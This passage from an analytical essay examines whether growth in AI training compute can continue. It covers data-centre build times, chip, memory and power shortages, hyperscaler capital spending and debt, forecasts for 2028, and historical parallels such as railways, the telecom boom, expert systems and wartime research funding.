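| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold rise in compute adds about a year to lead times. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

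The argument depends on investors waiting as well as on slow construction. A company that orders a new site every year will open one every year, however long each takes to build. Growth slows if lead times keep lengthening, or if investors won't fund the next site until the last one has earned money. Edelman and Ho accept that investors might not wait if benchmarks became good enough to predict economic returns.

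They also accept that builders can shorten lead times. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size normally take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build faster still. Edelman and Ho thought the added delay might be as little as four months for each tenfold increase. Their forecast covers a lab's whole stock of compute, and they expected that training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two because labs could move compute from other uses.

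So far, OpenAI's spending growth has sped up. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a threefold increase on 2025 and well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. But OpenAI's plans include some slowing. It forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year over the previous two years.

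### The largest sites in 2026 and 2028

Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expresses computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. In late November 2026 Epoch AI put the Abilene site at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP a second, almost exactly what Nesov had expected for 2026. The largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.48 million. That is about 200 times the computing power of the system that trained GPT-4 four years earlier, so the largest site has grown slightly faster than Nesov's figure of 3.55 times a year.

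Some data centres are also being built faster than Edelman and Ho expected. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to draw more than 1.5 GW by late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects about 1.6 GW in 2028. Colossus 2 had no working chips in February 2025 and drew more than 1.2 GW by November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years, while Edelman and Ho allowed two to three.

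The outlook for 2027 and 2028 is weaker. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend as Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, opened. Hyperion is forecast to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. The trend line would be above 5 million by then, so the planned sites are below it but within the range of error.

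The sites planned for 2028 are much further below Nesov's path. His $140 billion system of 2028 would do 1.5 × 10²² FLOP a second, equal to 15 million H100s. The largest site planned for that year, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should draw about 2.3 GW. If it matches Hyperion's computing power per watt, it will have about 5 million H100-equivalents, a third of Nesov's figure. The computing power of the largest system would then have grown about 700-fold from 2022 to 2028, or threefold a year. In the discussion of his post, Nesov had guessed that 2 GW sites were more likely than 5 GW ones in 2028, and that the larger ones would follow in 2029–2031.

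A lab could make up the difference by training one model across several sites. Google has done this for a Gemini model, and *AI in 2030* forecasts that the practice will spread, though in June 2026 Epoch AI still described linked campuses as uncommon. A large site may divide its chips among many customers and tasks, leaving less compute for one run than the site's total.

### Chips, memory and packaging

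An AI chip needs three scarce components: a processor (called the logic), fast memory, and the advanced packaging that joins them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI logic, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

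In two analyses, Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 11% of its advanced logic. AI companies had little trouble getting more logic, because they could outbid the makers of phones and personal computers. They could not do the same for packaging and memory, which had almost no other buyers to outbid. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that he had not seen such a gap between demand and supply in 25 years in the industry.

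The spare logic capacity, the one-off source in the reader's account, is disappearing. If AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and compute per unit of silicon grows 1.35-fold, AI will need about 1.9 times as much silicon each year. Starting from 11% in 2025, it would use nearly 80% of 2025's advanced capacity by 2028. Capacity will expand, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. But Edelman and Ho estimate that a new factory takes four to five years, so any that open in time to relieve a shortage in 2028 must already be under way. A reader of Nesov's post independently expected factory capacity to become a constraint around then.

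Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reported in March that TSMC was short of wafers for its 3-nanometre process, a recent manufacturing generation, as AI chip designers all moved to it at once. They also reported that rents were rising even for chips almost two generations old. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity*, from April 2026, describes customers who could not get packaging from TSMC turning to Intel and to specialist packaging firms. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reported TrendForce's forecast that the packaging shortage would ease slightly by 2027, when TSMC plans to have expanded its packaging capacity by more than 60%.

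These shortages raised prices but did not stop growth. The compute that chip makers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Most of the increase came from shipping about 65% more chips, and the rest from a more powerful design. A shortage of one component therefore seems more like a delay while other suppliers catch up than a fixed limit, at least as long as buyers keep paying the higher prices.

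### Power

Chips' performance per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and their performance per dollar has grown at about the same rate. Each dollar spent on chips therefore adds roughly as much demand for electricity as it did years ago, and a lab that doubles its budget needs about twice the power. Consistent with this, the recorded power of the largest site doubled every ten months from mid-2024, or grew 2.3-fold a year, which is close to Nesov's figure of 2.35-fold for growth in cost.

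A limit on power would therefore slow the growth of compute about as much as a limit on money. If a lab could get no more electricity, it could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, and its compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, as it would on a flat budget.

By late 2026 the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks could draw 20.4 GW including cooling, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI compares world capacity, which is larger, with New York State's peak of about 31 GW. On current trends, according to *AI in 2030*, the largest training run would need about 10 GW by 2030, as much as only the largest power plants produce. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

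Training across several sites would spread the demand over several grids. Developers can also add solar panels and batteries, or burn gas on site without waiting for a grid connection. According to *AI in 2030*, training runs larger than a few gigawatts may prove unmanageable by 2030, but the largest will probably reach at least several gigawatts. A 3 GW run would have less than a third of the compute of a 10 GW run, putting it about a year behind at recent growth rates.

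### A forecast of an imminent slowdown

Forecasters have predicted an end to compute growth before. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined a trend that OpenAI researchers had identified in 2018, in which the compute used to train the most demanding models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year.

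Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of training models on the trend line at Google's rates for renting chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, would have cost at least $1.65 million. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021, more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later.

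Estimates of chip supply led to a similar conclusion. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a model on the trend line would need all of them running nonstop for three years. They knew this estimate was rough, but growth was so fast that a tenfold error would move the date of the limit by only one year. At Nesov's slower growth rate of 3.55 times a year, the same error would move it by nearly two years, so today's forecasts of a limit depend more on accurate supply data.

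Some experts also questioned whether developers could spread the leading kind of model over many more chips than they already had. Large models no longer fit on one processor, and passing data between processors slows training.

The forecast was right that the trend would not continue. Nesov estimates that GPT-4, trained in 2022, used less than a quarter of the compute that the trend line gave for the end of 2021. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later found that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly at the start of the 2020s than in most of the 2010s.

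Lohn and Musser wrongly expected researchers to turn from "more compute" towards better algorithms and specialised applications, and they advised governments to invest in talent instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power. Developers kept buying compute, and training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year in Epoch AI's series, which is longer than OpenAI's and covers many more models. The limit on how many chips developers could coordinate also rose. One of the largest runs Lohn and Musser described used 4,480 chips, and by 2024 xAI was training Grok 3 on about 100,000.

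An elevenfold yearly rise could not last, but growth settled at a rate that still transformed the field within a few years. Nesov's argument could fail in the same way if investment slowed without levelling off. It is stronger in one respect, because he extrapolates growth that has already slowed, and the systems he prices are real projects with known costs.

### The case for growth to 2030

*AI in 2030* starts from the opposite position to Lohn and Musser, treating continued growth as the default and looking for anything that could clearly stop it. If growth continues, the largest models of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest models when Epoch AI wrote the paper. The largest AI cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to do that much computation.

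Epoch AI expects most of the growth to come from larger clusters. Developers have already lengthened training runs and cannot gain much more that way, because a run that takes too long falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. The length of leading runs seems to have settled at around two months. Epoch AI also doesn't expect demand from users to crowd out training. A better-trained model needs less compute to answer each question equally well, so labs gain by splitting compute about evenly between training and answering users. Epoch AI cites spending plans that run to 2028 as evidence that investors will fund the growth for at least the next few years.

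This conflicts less with Nesov's forecast than it appears to. His 2028 system could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If budgets then stayed flat and price-performance rose 1.4 times a year, the 2030 figure would be about 10²⁹, the same as Epoch AI's. Compute could therefore reach the level forecast in *AI in 2030* by that year even if growth had slowed from 2028. Epoch AI's forecast ends in 2030, so it doesn't contradict the slow growth that Nesov projects for the decades after that. Judging by the sites planned for 2028, both forecasts may be somewhat high for a single location.

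Epoch AI's likely reasons for a break in the trend include tight regulation, lost investor confidence, and shortages of chips and energy. It notes that a recession or a war could also disrupt investment. Automated research could instead make progress faster than the trend. Chips and memory were already in short supply by 2026, but the shortages had raised prices more than they had slowed construction.

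Epoch AI considers investment the largest uncertainty. It judges that companies can overcome the technical obstacles until 2030, but only if they can keep spending two to three times as much on their largest models each year as they did the year before.

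## Investment that depends on expected profit

Most of the money for AI data centres comes from five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. All five are hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres and rent out part of the computing power. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compares the capital expenditure in the companies' filings with the size of the American economy.

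| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Growth over the previous year | | 51% | 69% | 98% | 44% |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The shares are rough because they divide worldwide spending by US output alone. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, but they leave out xAI and the smaller data-centre firms, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. No company had given formal guidance for 2027 by June 2026, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed leases, contracts and customers' commitments.

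*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, more than the $690 billion that Wachter and Wachter forecast for the same four companies. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. That would be a record, but their spending growth would slow from about 100% a year to under 40%.

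### The limit on a rising share

No industry's share of the economy can double every year for long. If the five companies' investment doubled each year as a share of US GDP, it would rise from 2.4% in 2026 to 19.2% in 2029 and over 38% in 2030. The 2029 figure would exceed the 2026 share for all private fixed investment in the United States, including houses, factories, machinery and software, which is about 17%. World output is a looser limit, since the companies build and sell abroad, but it would not leave room for many more doublings either.

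A slower rise is still arithmetically possible, though. If the share grew by 30% a year, it would reach 6.9% in 2030, close to the 6.6% that American housing reached in 2005. Whether companies would invest that much depends on what they earn.

### Spending and income

An investment boom can pay for itself if income from past investment grows as fast as new investment. If income grows more slowly, spending on data centres takes a larger share of incoming cash each year, and eventually all of it.

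Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. From spring 2023 to early 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was passing it. Alphabet was due to follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

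Alphabet, Meta and Amazon were already spending more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion came partly from a European fine and from stocks of chips that it plans to sell. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, swung from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion over the past year.

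A company can run a cash deficit and still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life, which Alphabet puts at six years. Most of the spending for 2026 will therefore reduce profits in later years, and the companies will have to absorb those costs even if AI income disappoints.

So far AI brings in much less than it costs. *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) sets planned capex of $660–690 billion against perhaps $50–100 billion of AI revenue. This comparison is unfair to a young industry, since a data centre earns nothing until it opens and then earns for years. A fairer test is how much the equipment must earn each year to justify its cost. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value annually and that investors want a 15% return. Each dollar of equipment must then earn 40 cents a year after running costs. On their spending figures,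 the five companies will end 2026 with about $800 billion more equipment than they had in 2022, which would need to earn about $320 billion a year. By the end of 2027, the added equipment would need to earn about $620 billion a year.

Income is growing quickly, at least in the cloud businesses. Sales at Amazon's cloud unit rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That growth adds about $52 billion of sales over a full year, roughly what the unit now invests in a single quarter. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure grew 48%, and Google Cloud's more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply, so a lack of data centres, rather than of customers, seems to be limiting sales.

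But some of the largest customers are AI labs that pay with investors' money. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors stopped funding the labs, cloud revenue would fall just when the hyperscalers needed it to justify what they had built. Competition that lowers AI prices would also make the required income harder to reach.

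Shareholders have begun to react. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud business had doubled. Microsoft's shares rose, and it was the only one of the four largest spenders still generating spare cash.

### How far borrowing can carry the boom

Companies can keep spending beyond their income by borrowing or selling shares. The five hyperscalers issued $121 billion of bonds in the United States in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures in *The Crossover* (scenarica, 2026). Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares (The Decoder, *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*).

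Oracle has gone further than the rest, raising its capex from 47% of operating cash flow in its 2022 financial year to 174% in 2026, according to Calcalist. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that S&P then downgraded the company, and that lenders came to demand almost as much extra interest from it as from companies with a junk rating. It also reports that some stronger hyperscalers had to pay about 0.15 percentage points more interest in the summer, when the market had to absorb an extra $75 billion of bonds.

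JPMorgan saw this as a matter of price, not capacity. It estimated in August that the hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more in high-grade bonds, according to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026). If capex and operating cash flow were both $755 billion in 2026 and kept growing at their recent rates of 70% and 23% a year, capex would exceed cash flow by about $355 billion in 2027, $1 trillion in 2028 and $2.3 trillion in 2029. The companies would then use up the $1.7 trillion early in 2029, or during 2028 if capex doubled every year. Faster growth in income would delay these dates, but borrowing alone would extend the boom by only about two years.

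### What the spending shows about expectations

Wachter and Wachter infer the beliefs behind the spending by asking how much more productive AI must have become for the investment to break even.

In their model, a company wants AI equipment in proportion to AI's productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, the company wants twice as much equipment. They assume that the $155 billion the five companies spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out that year. If a quarter wears out annually, the companies then owned $620 billion of equipment. Their spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that stock. Part of it pays for replacements, and the rest reveals how much bigger they want the stock to be:

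jump in productivity = (3.95 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year. The 1.75 is one new stock plus replacements for a quarter of it in each of three years. If productivity rose less than 2.7-fold, the investment would lose money. The productivity increase applies only to the AI sector, which is about 3% of the model's economy before the boom, so by itself it would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030.

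Managers must expect a 2.7-fold jump if they are trying to make a profit. Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why managers might be wrong. They could all be too optimistic together, like the companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or their companies could be racing for a prize that only some can win, with each investing as if it will win, so that total investment is too high. To examine the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The required jump still ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. So a race alone would not explain the spending, but the calculation doesn't show whether each company's expectations are realistic. More than two-fifths of the spending used to calculate the 2.7 figure is also an estimate for a year that hadn't begun.

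Even if the managers are right, spending in the model falls unless productivity jumps again. A jump sets off a burst of investment while companies enlarge their capital stock. Once the stock is large enough, they only have to replace what wears out. With no further jump, AI capex would settle at about $441 billion a year after 2030, around two-fifths of the 2027 estimate. One more jump would keep it near the 2027 level, at $1,186 billion, and two more would raise it to $3,192 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of a new jump in each of 2029 and 2030, but they chose that figure to represent complete uncertainty, not because they had evidence for it.

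The slowdown argument is harder to rebut than a warning about a bubble because it also applies if AI succeeds. Budgets could stop growing because AI fails to deliver, or because it delivers a one-time gain and companies finish building what they need to get it.

### Forecasts for 2028

By late 2026, several forecasters expected spending growth to end, or nearly end, in 2028. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) collected most of these forecasts. The Swiss bank UBS's July forecast appears in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read). The last column shows how fast compute purchases would grow if price-performance kept improving 1.4-fold a year.

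| Forecaster | What it counts | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | Growth in compute bought, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies' capex | | 12% | 1.57 times |
| UBS | Hyperscalers' capex | 25% | 6% | 1.48 times |
| JPMorgan | All AI capex | Nearly 100%, to $1.4 trillion | Close to flat from early in the year | About 1.4 times |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | A fall of about 10% | 1.26 times |

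All four results are less than half of Nesov's figure for the recent growth of leading training systems. JPMorgan also expects the industry to build 151 GW of data centres from 2027 to 2031 at a cost of $7 trillion. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027, so the bank expects a long plateau in spending.

Other forecasts also show growth in spending slowing. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus that hyperscaler capex will stay at roughly 3% of GDP from 2027 to 2029, so spending would grow only about as fast as the economy. According to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026), S&P's ratings arm generally assumes that capex growth will moderate from 2028, and it expects six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to spend more cash than they earn until 2029.

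Several of these forecasters have a stake in the boom. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and UBS earn fees for arranging bond and share sales, which seems to give them a reason to predict more growth. But bond buyers worry about oversupply, and a plateau would reassure them. 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) reports JPMorgan's view that slower growth would make the supply of debt more predictable. The bank was still recommending Oracle's bonds after the downgrade. S&P's income comes mostly from the companies it rates. Capital Economics sells research and does not arrange deals, and its forecast is the gloomiest of the four.

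Analysts have also underestimated this boom. Their consensus forecast for 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). If their 2028 forecasts were too low by the same proportion, capex would grow 50% that year instead of staying flat.

Some people in the industry expect just that. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that its cloud unit could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that the company could pay for it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has forecast industry-wide spending of several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Both men need investors to believe them, so signed contracts are better evidence than their predictions. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. Those commitments cover several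 years, though, so they make a collapse in spending less likely but don't require spending to grow.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* argues that this boom is unusual because rich companies are funding it. Lenders and small firms could not keep earlier booms going once returns disappointed. Companies with large profits elsewhere can keep subsidising AI, which protects this boom from the bankruptcies that ended others but may also prolong overinvestment.

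A plateau in industry spending would not immediately stop the largest training runs from growing, because the leading labs could still take a larger share of the world's compute.

### AI and earlier surges as shares of GDP

Comparisons with earlier surges depend on what each author counts. For railways and telecoms, *Just how much are we spending on AI?* divides spending in the peak year by GDP in that year. Its figure for American railways around 1870 is 6%, although another published estimate puts railway spending in the 1860s nearer 2%. For telecoms, an analyst's estimate in Advisor Perspectives (2025) is 1%, Slok's is 1.2% in 2000, and Wachter and Wachter's is about 1.5%.

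The same method overstates spending on the government programmes. *Just how much are we spending on AI?* puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP, but the sum it uses is close to the cost of the whole project, not of one year. Its 0.7% for Apollo matches NASA's entire budget in 1966. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending in its peak year and Apollo took 2.2%. Federal spending was over 40% of GDP in 1944 and under 20% in 1966, so each programme peaked at about 0.4% of GDP.

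Definitions of AI investment vary even more. Apricitas (2026) gets 3.5% of GDP by adding data-centre construction to all American investment in software and computers, much of which has little to do with AI. A series from Epoch AI is narrower than the company totals because it counts only data-centre investment inside the United States. The table uses the companies' worldwide capex.

| Surge | Peak share of US GDP in one year | Duration | Who paid |
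|---|---|---|---|
| American railways | About 6%, or nearer 2% on another estimate | Several decades from 1850, with crashes | Private investors, many of them European |
| Telecoms | 1.0–1.5% | About five years, 1995–2000 | Private investors, largely lenders |
| Manhattan Project | About 0.4% | Five financial years | US government |
| Apollo | About 0.4% | Fourteen financial years | US government |
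| AI | 1.2% in 2025, 2.4% forecast for 2026 | Since about 2024 | Large companies, from their own cash and increasingly from lenders |

AI already takes about six times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. The two government programmes together cost $120 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $185 billion in today's money. Four companies spent more than that on capex in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

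The share of GDP a surge takes up does not predict how long it lasts. The Manhattan Project and Apollo peaked at the same share, but Apollo ran nearly three times as long. Railways took a larger share than telecoms and expanded for much longer because they kept finding traffic for new lines, while telecom companies ran out of customers for new cable. How long the AI surge lasts depends more on income than on share of GDP, at least until that share becomes several times larger.

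### What private booms left behind

American railway track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. Wachter and Wachter take this as the closest precedent for AI and find it encouraging. The country abandoned about 63% of the track, but only decades later, after cars and motorways had taken the traffic. Income per person had nearly tripled in the meantime.

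The railway figures also show that growth can slow while a technology keeps spreading. Track mileage grew about 7.5% a year up to 1890 and only 1.7% a year after that. AI compute could similarly keep becoming more plentiful and useful while growing much more slowly.

Telecom companies spent $47 billion on capital investment in 1995 and $121 billion in 2000. When the boom ended, they were using less than 3% of the fibre they had laid, and 23 of them went bankrupt. But the cable still worked, so companies that bought it cheaply could carry internet traffic for years without laying their own.

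AI chips do not keep their value nearly as well as fibre. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. After a crash, later companies could still use the buildings and power connections, much as they used the fibre. But most of the money would have gone on chips, which Wachter and Wachter estimate lose a quarter of their value each year, leaving less than a third after four years.

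The companies therefore have to keep spending heavily just to maintain the value of their equipment. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, they will own about $2.2 trillion of equipment at the end of 2027, and replacing a quarter of it would cost $540 billion a year, half of their 2027 capex. If capex fell by more than half, the value of the equipment would shrink. Total compute might still grow, since each dollar buys better chips every year, but more slowly than under Nesov's flat budgets.

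A chip's age matters less when chips are scarce, as rising rents for older models showed in early 2026. A crash would make age matter more again, because demand would collapse while the existing chips kept running. Research labs and small companies could rent compute very cheaply for a few years, and some would use it to develop better methods. This benefit would be much shorter than the decades of use that railways and fibre provided.

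### The expert-systems bust

AI has had its own commercial bust. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had written down after interviewing human specialists. One of the best known, R1, worked out how to configure the minicomputers that the Digital Equipment Corporation sold. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). That was about 0.02% of American GDP at the time, a hundredth of AI investment's share in 2026.

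Expert systems gave unreliable answers to questions slightly outside their rules, could not learn, and cost a lot to keep up to date. Many also solved the wrong problem. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because diagnosis is a small part of their work. Firms such as Symbolics sold special workstations for these programs, but general-purpose machines from companies with many more customers soon overtook them.

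Businesses stopped investing in AI in the late 1980s, and research funding shrank too. Researchers avoided the term "AI" in grant proposals. Funders favoured particular applications, such as image understanding and planning, over general approaches. Expert systems survived inside ordinary software. Oracle, for example, built rule processing into its databases.

A similar loss of confidence today would hurt research more directly, because the budgets that pay for data centres also pay for much of the research. Many AI researchers have moved from universities to companies because only companies can afford the largest models. Makers of specialised AI hardware are in a stronger position than Symbolics was, since they and their customers include some of the world's richest companies.

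AI kept progressing during the bust. While funding was low, researchers looked for ways to get knowledge from data instead of from interviews with experts, and began to develop statistical learning. Today's language models descend from that work, but the approach did not produce its breakthrough in computer vision until 2012.

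## Funding driven by war and crisis

Investors stopped funding expert systems when the returns disappointed. A government at war doesn't need a financial return, so it can pay for research that no investor would fund. The Second World War is the main example of crisis funding, and people who want AI to advance faster often call for a new Manhattan Project. But the atomic bomb was only one part of a much larger American research effort, and economists disagree about how the war as a whole affected technical progress.

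### The wartime research office

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, a former dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later Roosevelt turned Bush's committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and helped get new devices into production. Until then, the federal government had paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. OSRD spent $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through more than 2,000 contracts with universities and firms.

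*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how a weapons project moved through OSRD. Most good ideas came from small sections of civilian specialists who met with officers who had faced the problem in the field. A section drafted a proposal with a plan, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. OSRD could review a project within a week and then send a letter of intent, so contractors usually started work weeks or months before they signed anything. Contracts were short, such as six months, and OSRD was expected to renew them if the work went well. Each contract stated the problem and left the method to the researchers.

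OSRD put speed above both cost and spreading the money fairly. It chose institutions that already had the people and equipment, so ten universities received over 60% of its research money and MIT alone received 23%. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that this favoured elite institutions and shut out useful ideas from elsewhere.

Firms needed more persuading than universities. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best staff at cost and feared that the government might license the results to their competitors. After long negotiations, OSRD gave companies the first right to patent their inventions and reserved a free licence for military use. It kept ownership at the large university laboratories, where it had paid for much of the equipment, and in atomic research.

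When nobody knew which of several methods would work, OSRD often paid for all of them. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that this approach, which could look wasteful in peacetime, makes sense in a crisis because failing to solve the problem does far more harm than overspending on research. A government in a crisis should therefore err towards overspending, and should build factories before it knows which design will succeed.

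### Radar, penicillin and the bomb

Before the war, physicists already knew how to detect distant objects by their radio echoes, but the equipment was too primitive at the very high frequencies the military needed. In autumn 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves, and MIT set up a laboratory to build radar sets around it. The laboratory started work months before it had a contract and grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000. Its staff improved one technique through many versions, trained operators and followed the sets to the front. By 1945 it had supported work on over 100 radar systems, and the military had bought more than $3 billion of radar.

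Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. A decade later, a team at Oxford purified the active substance, penicillin, but could not make enough to test on people. When Howard Florey, one of the team's leaders, asked for American help in 1941, OSRD backed efforts both to grow far more of the mould and to make the molecule artificially.

For penicillin grown from mould, OSRD mostly persuaded reluctant companies to invest their own money. It showed them test results, passed information between them and arranged protection from competition law. Another agency then helped 20 firms build large plants. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943, enough for about 425 patients, to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, enough for about 650,000. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. Synthetic penicillin, which Bush had thought more promising,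 did not succeed during the war. Work on it may have delayed the plants, because firms feared that a cheap synthetic drug would make the plants worthless. Funding rival methods can therefore slow production as well as add expense.

The bomb depended on the newest science of the three. Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, in 1938–39, and OSRD and its predecessor paid for basic research on it, which they seldom did in other fields. By May 1942 researchers had five methods of producing material for a bomb, and the Army began building plants before anyone had proved that any of them would work at scale. That December a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but its apparatus would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Researchers abandoned two of the methods in 1943, and the Army's Manhattan Project took over the rest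 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project spent $2 billion, nearly all of it on engineering and production. OSRD's atomic contracts came to $19 million, about a hundredth as much.

All three programmes relied on discoveries made before the American effort began. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, said that the time for basic research was before a crisis, and that work in pure science mostly stopped during the war. OSRD chose projects by how soon they would produce results. Bush put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the rockets would not be ready in time for the war.

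The malaria programme shows how much the timing mattered. OSRD supported research or animal tests on over 14,000 compounds, and the work showed that chloroquine was effective. Chloroquine later transformed malaria treatment but arrived too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug sold before the war, once researchers had established that it was safe and the generals had ordered its use.

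When a war brings forward work that scientists already know how to attempt, a lull should follow, because less of that work is left for later years. If the war creates new possibilities, progress can stay faster after the emergency ends. During World War II, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development mostly brought work forward. Its research also led to chloroquine for malaria and to the modified penicillins that chemists developed in the 1950s from failed wartime research, but these treatments brought benefits only in peacetime.

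### Whether the war made the economy more productive

Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that it fell 1.4% a year in American manufacturing over that period, and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. By the end of the war, the same inputs therefore produced nearly a fifth less than in 1941.

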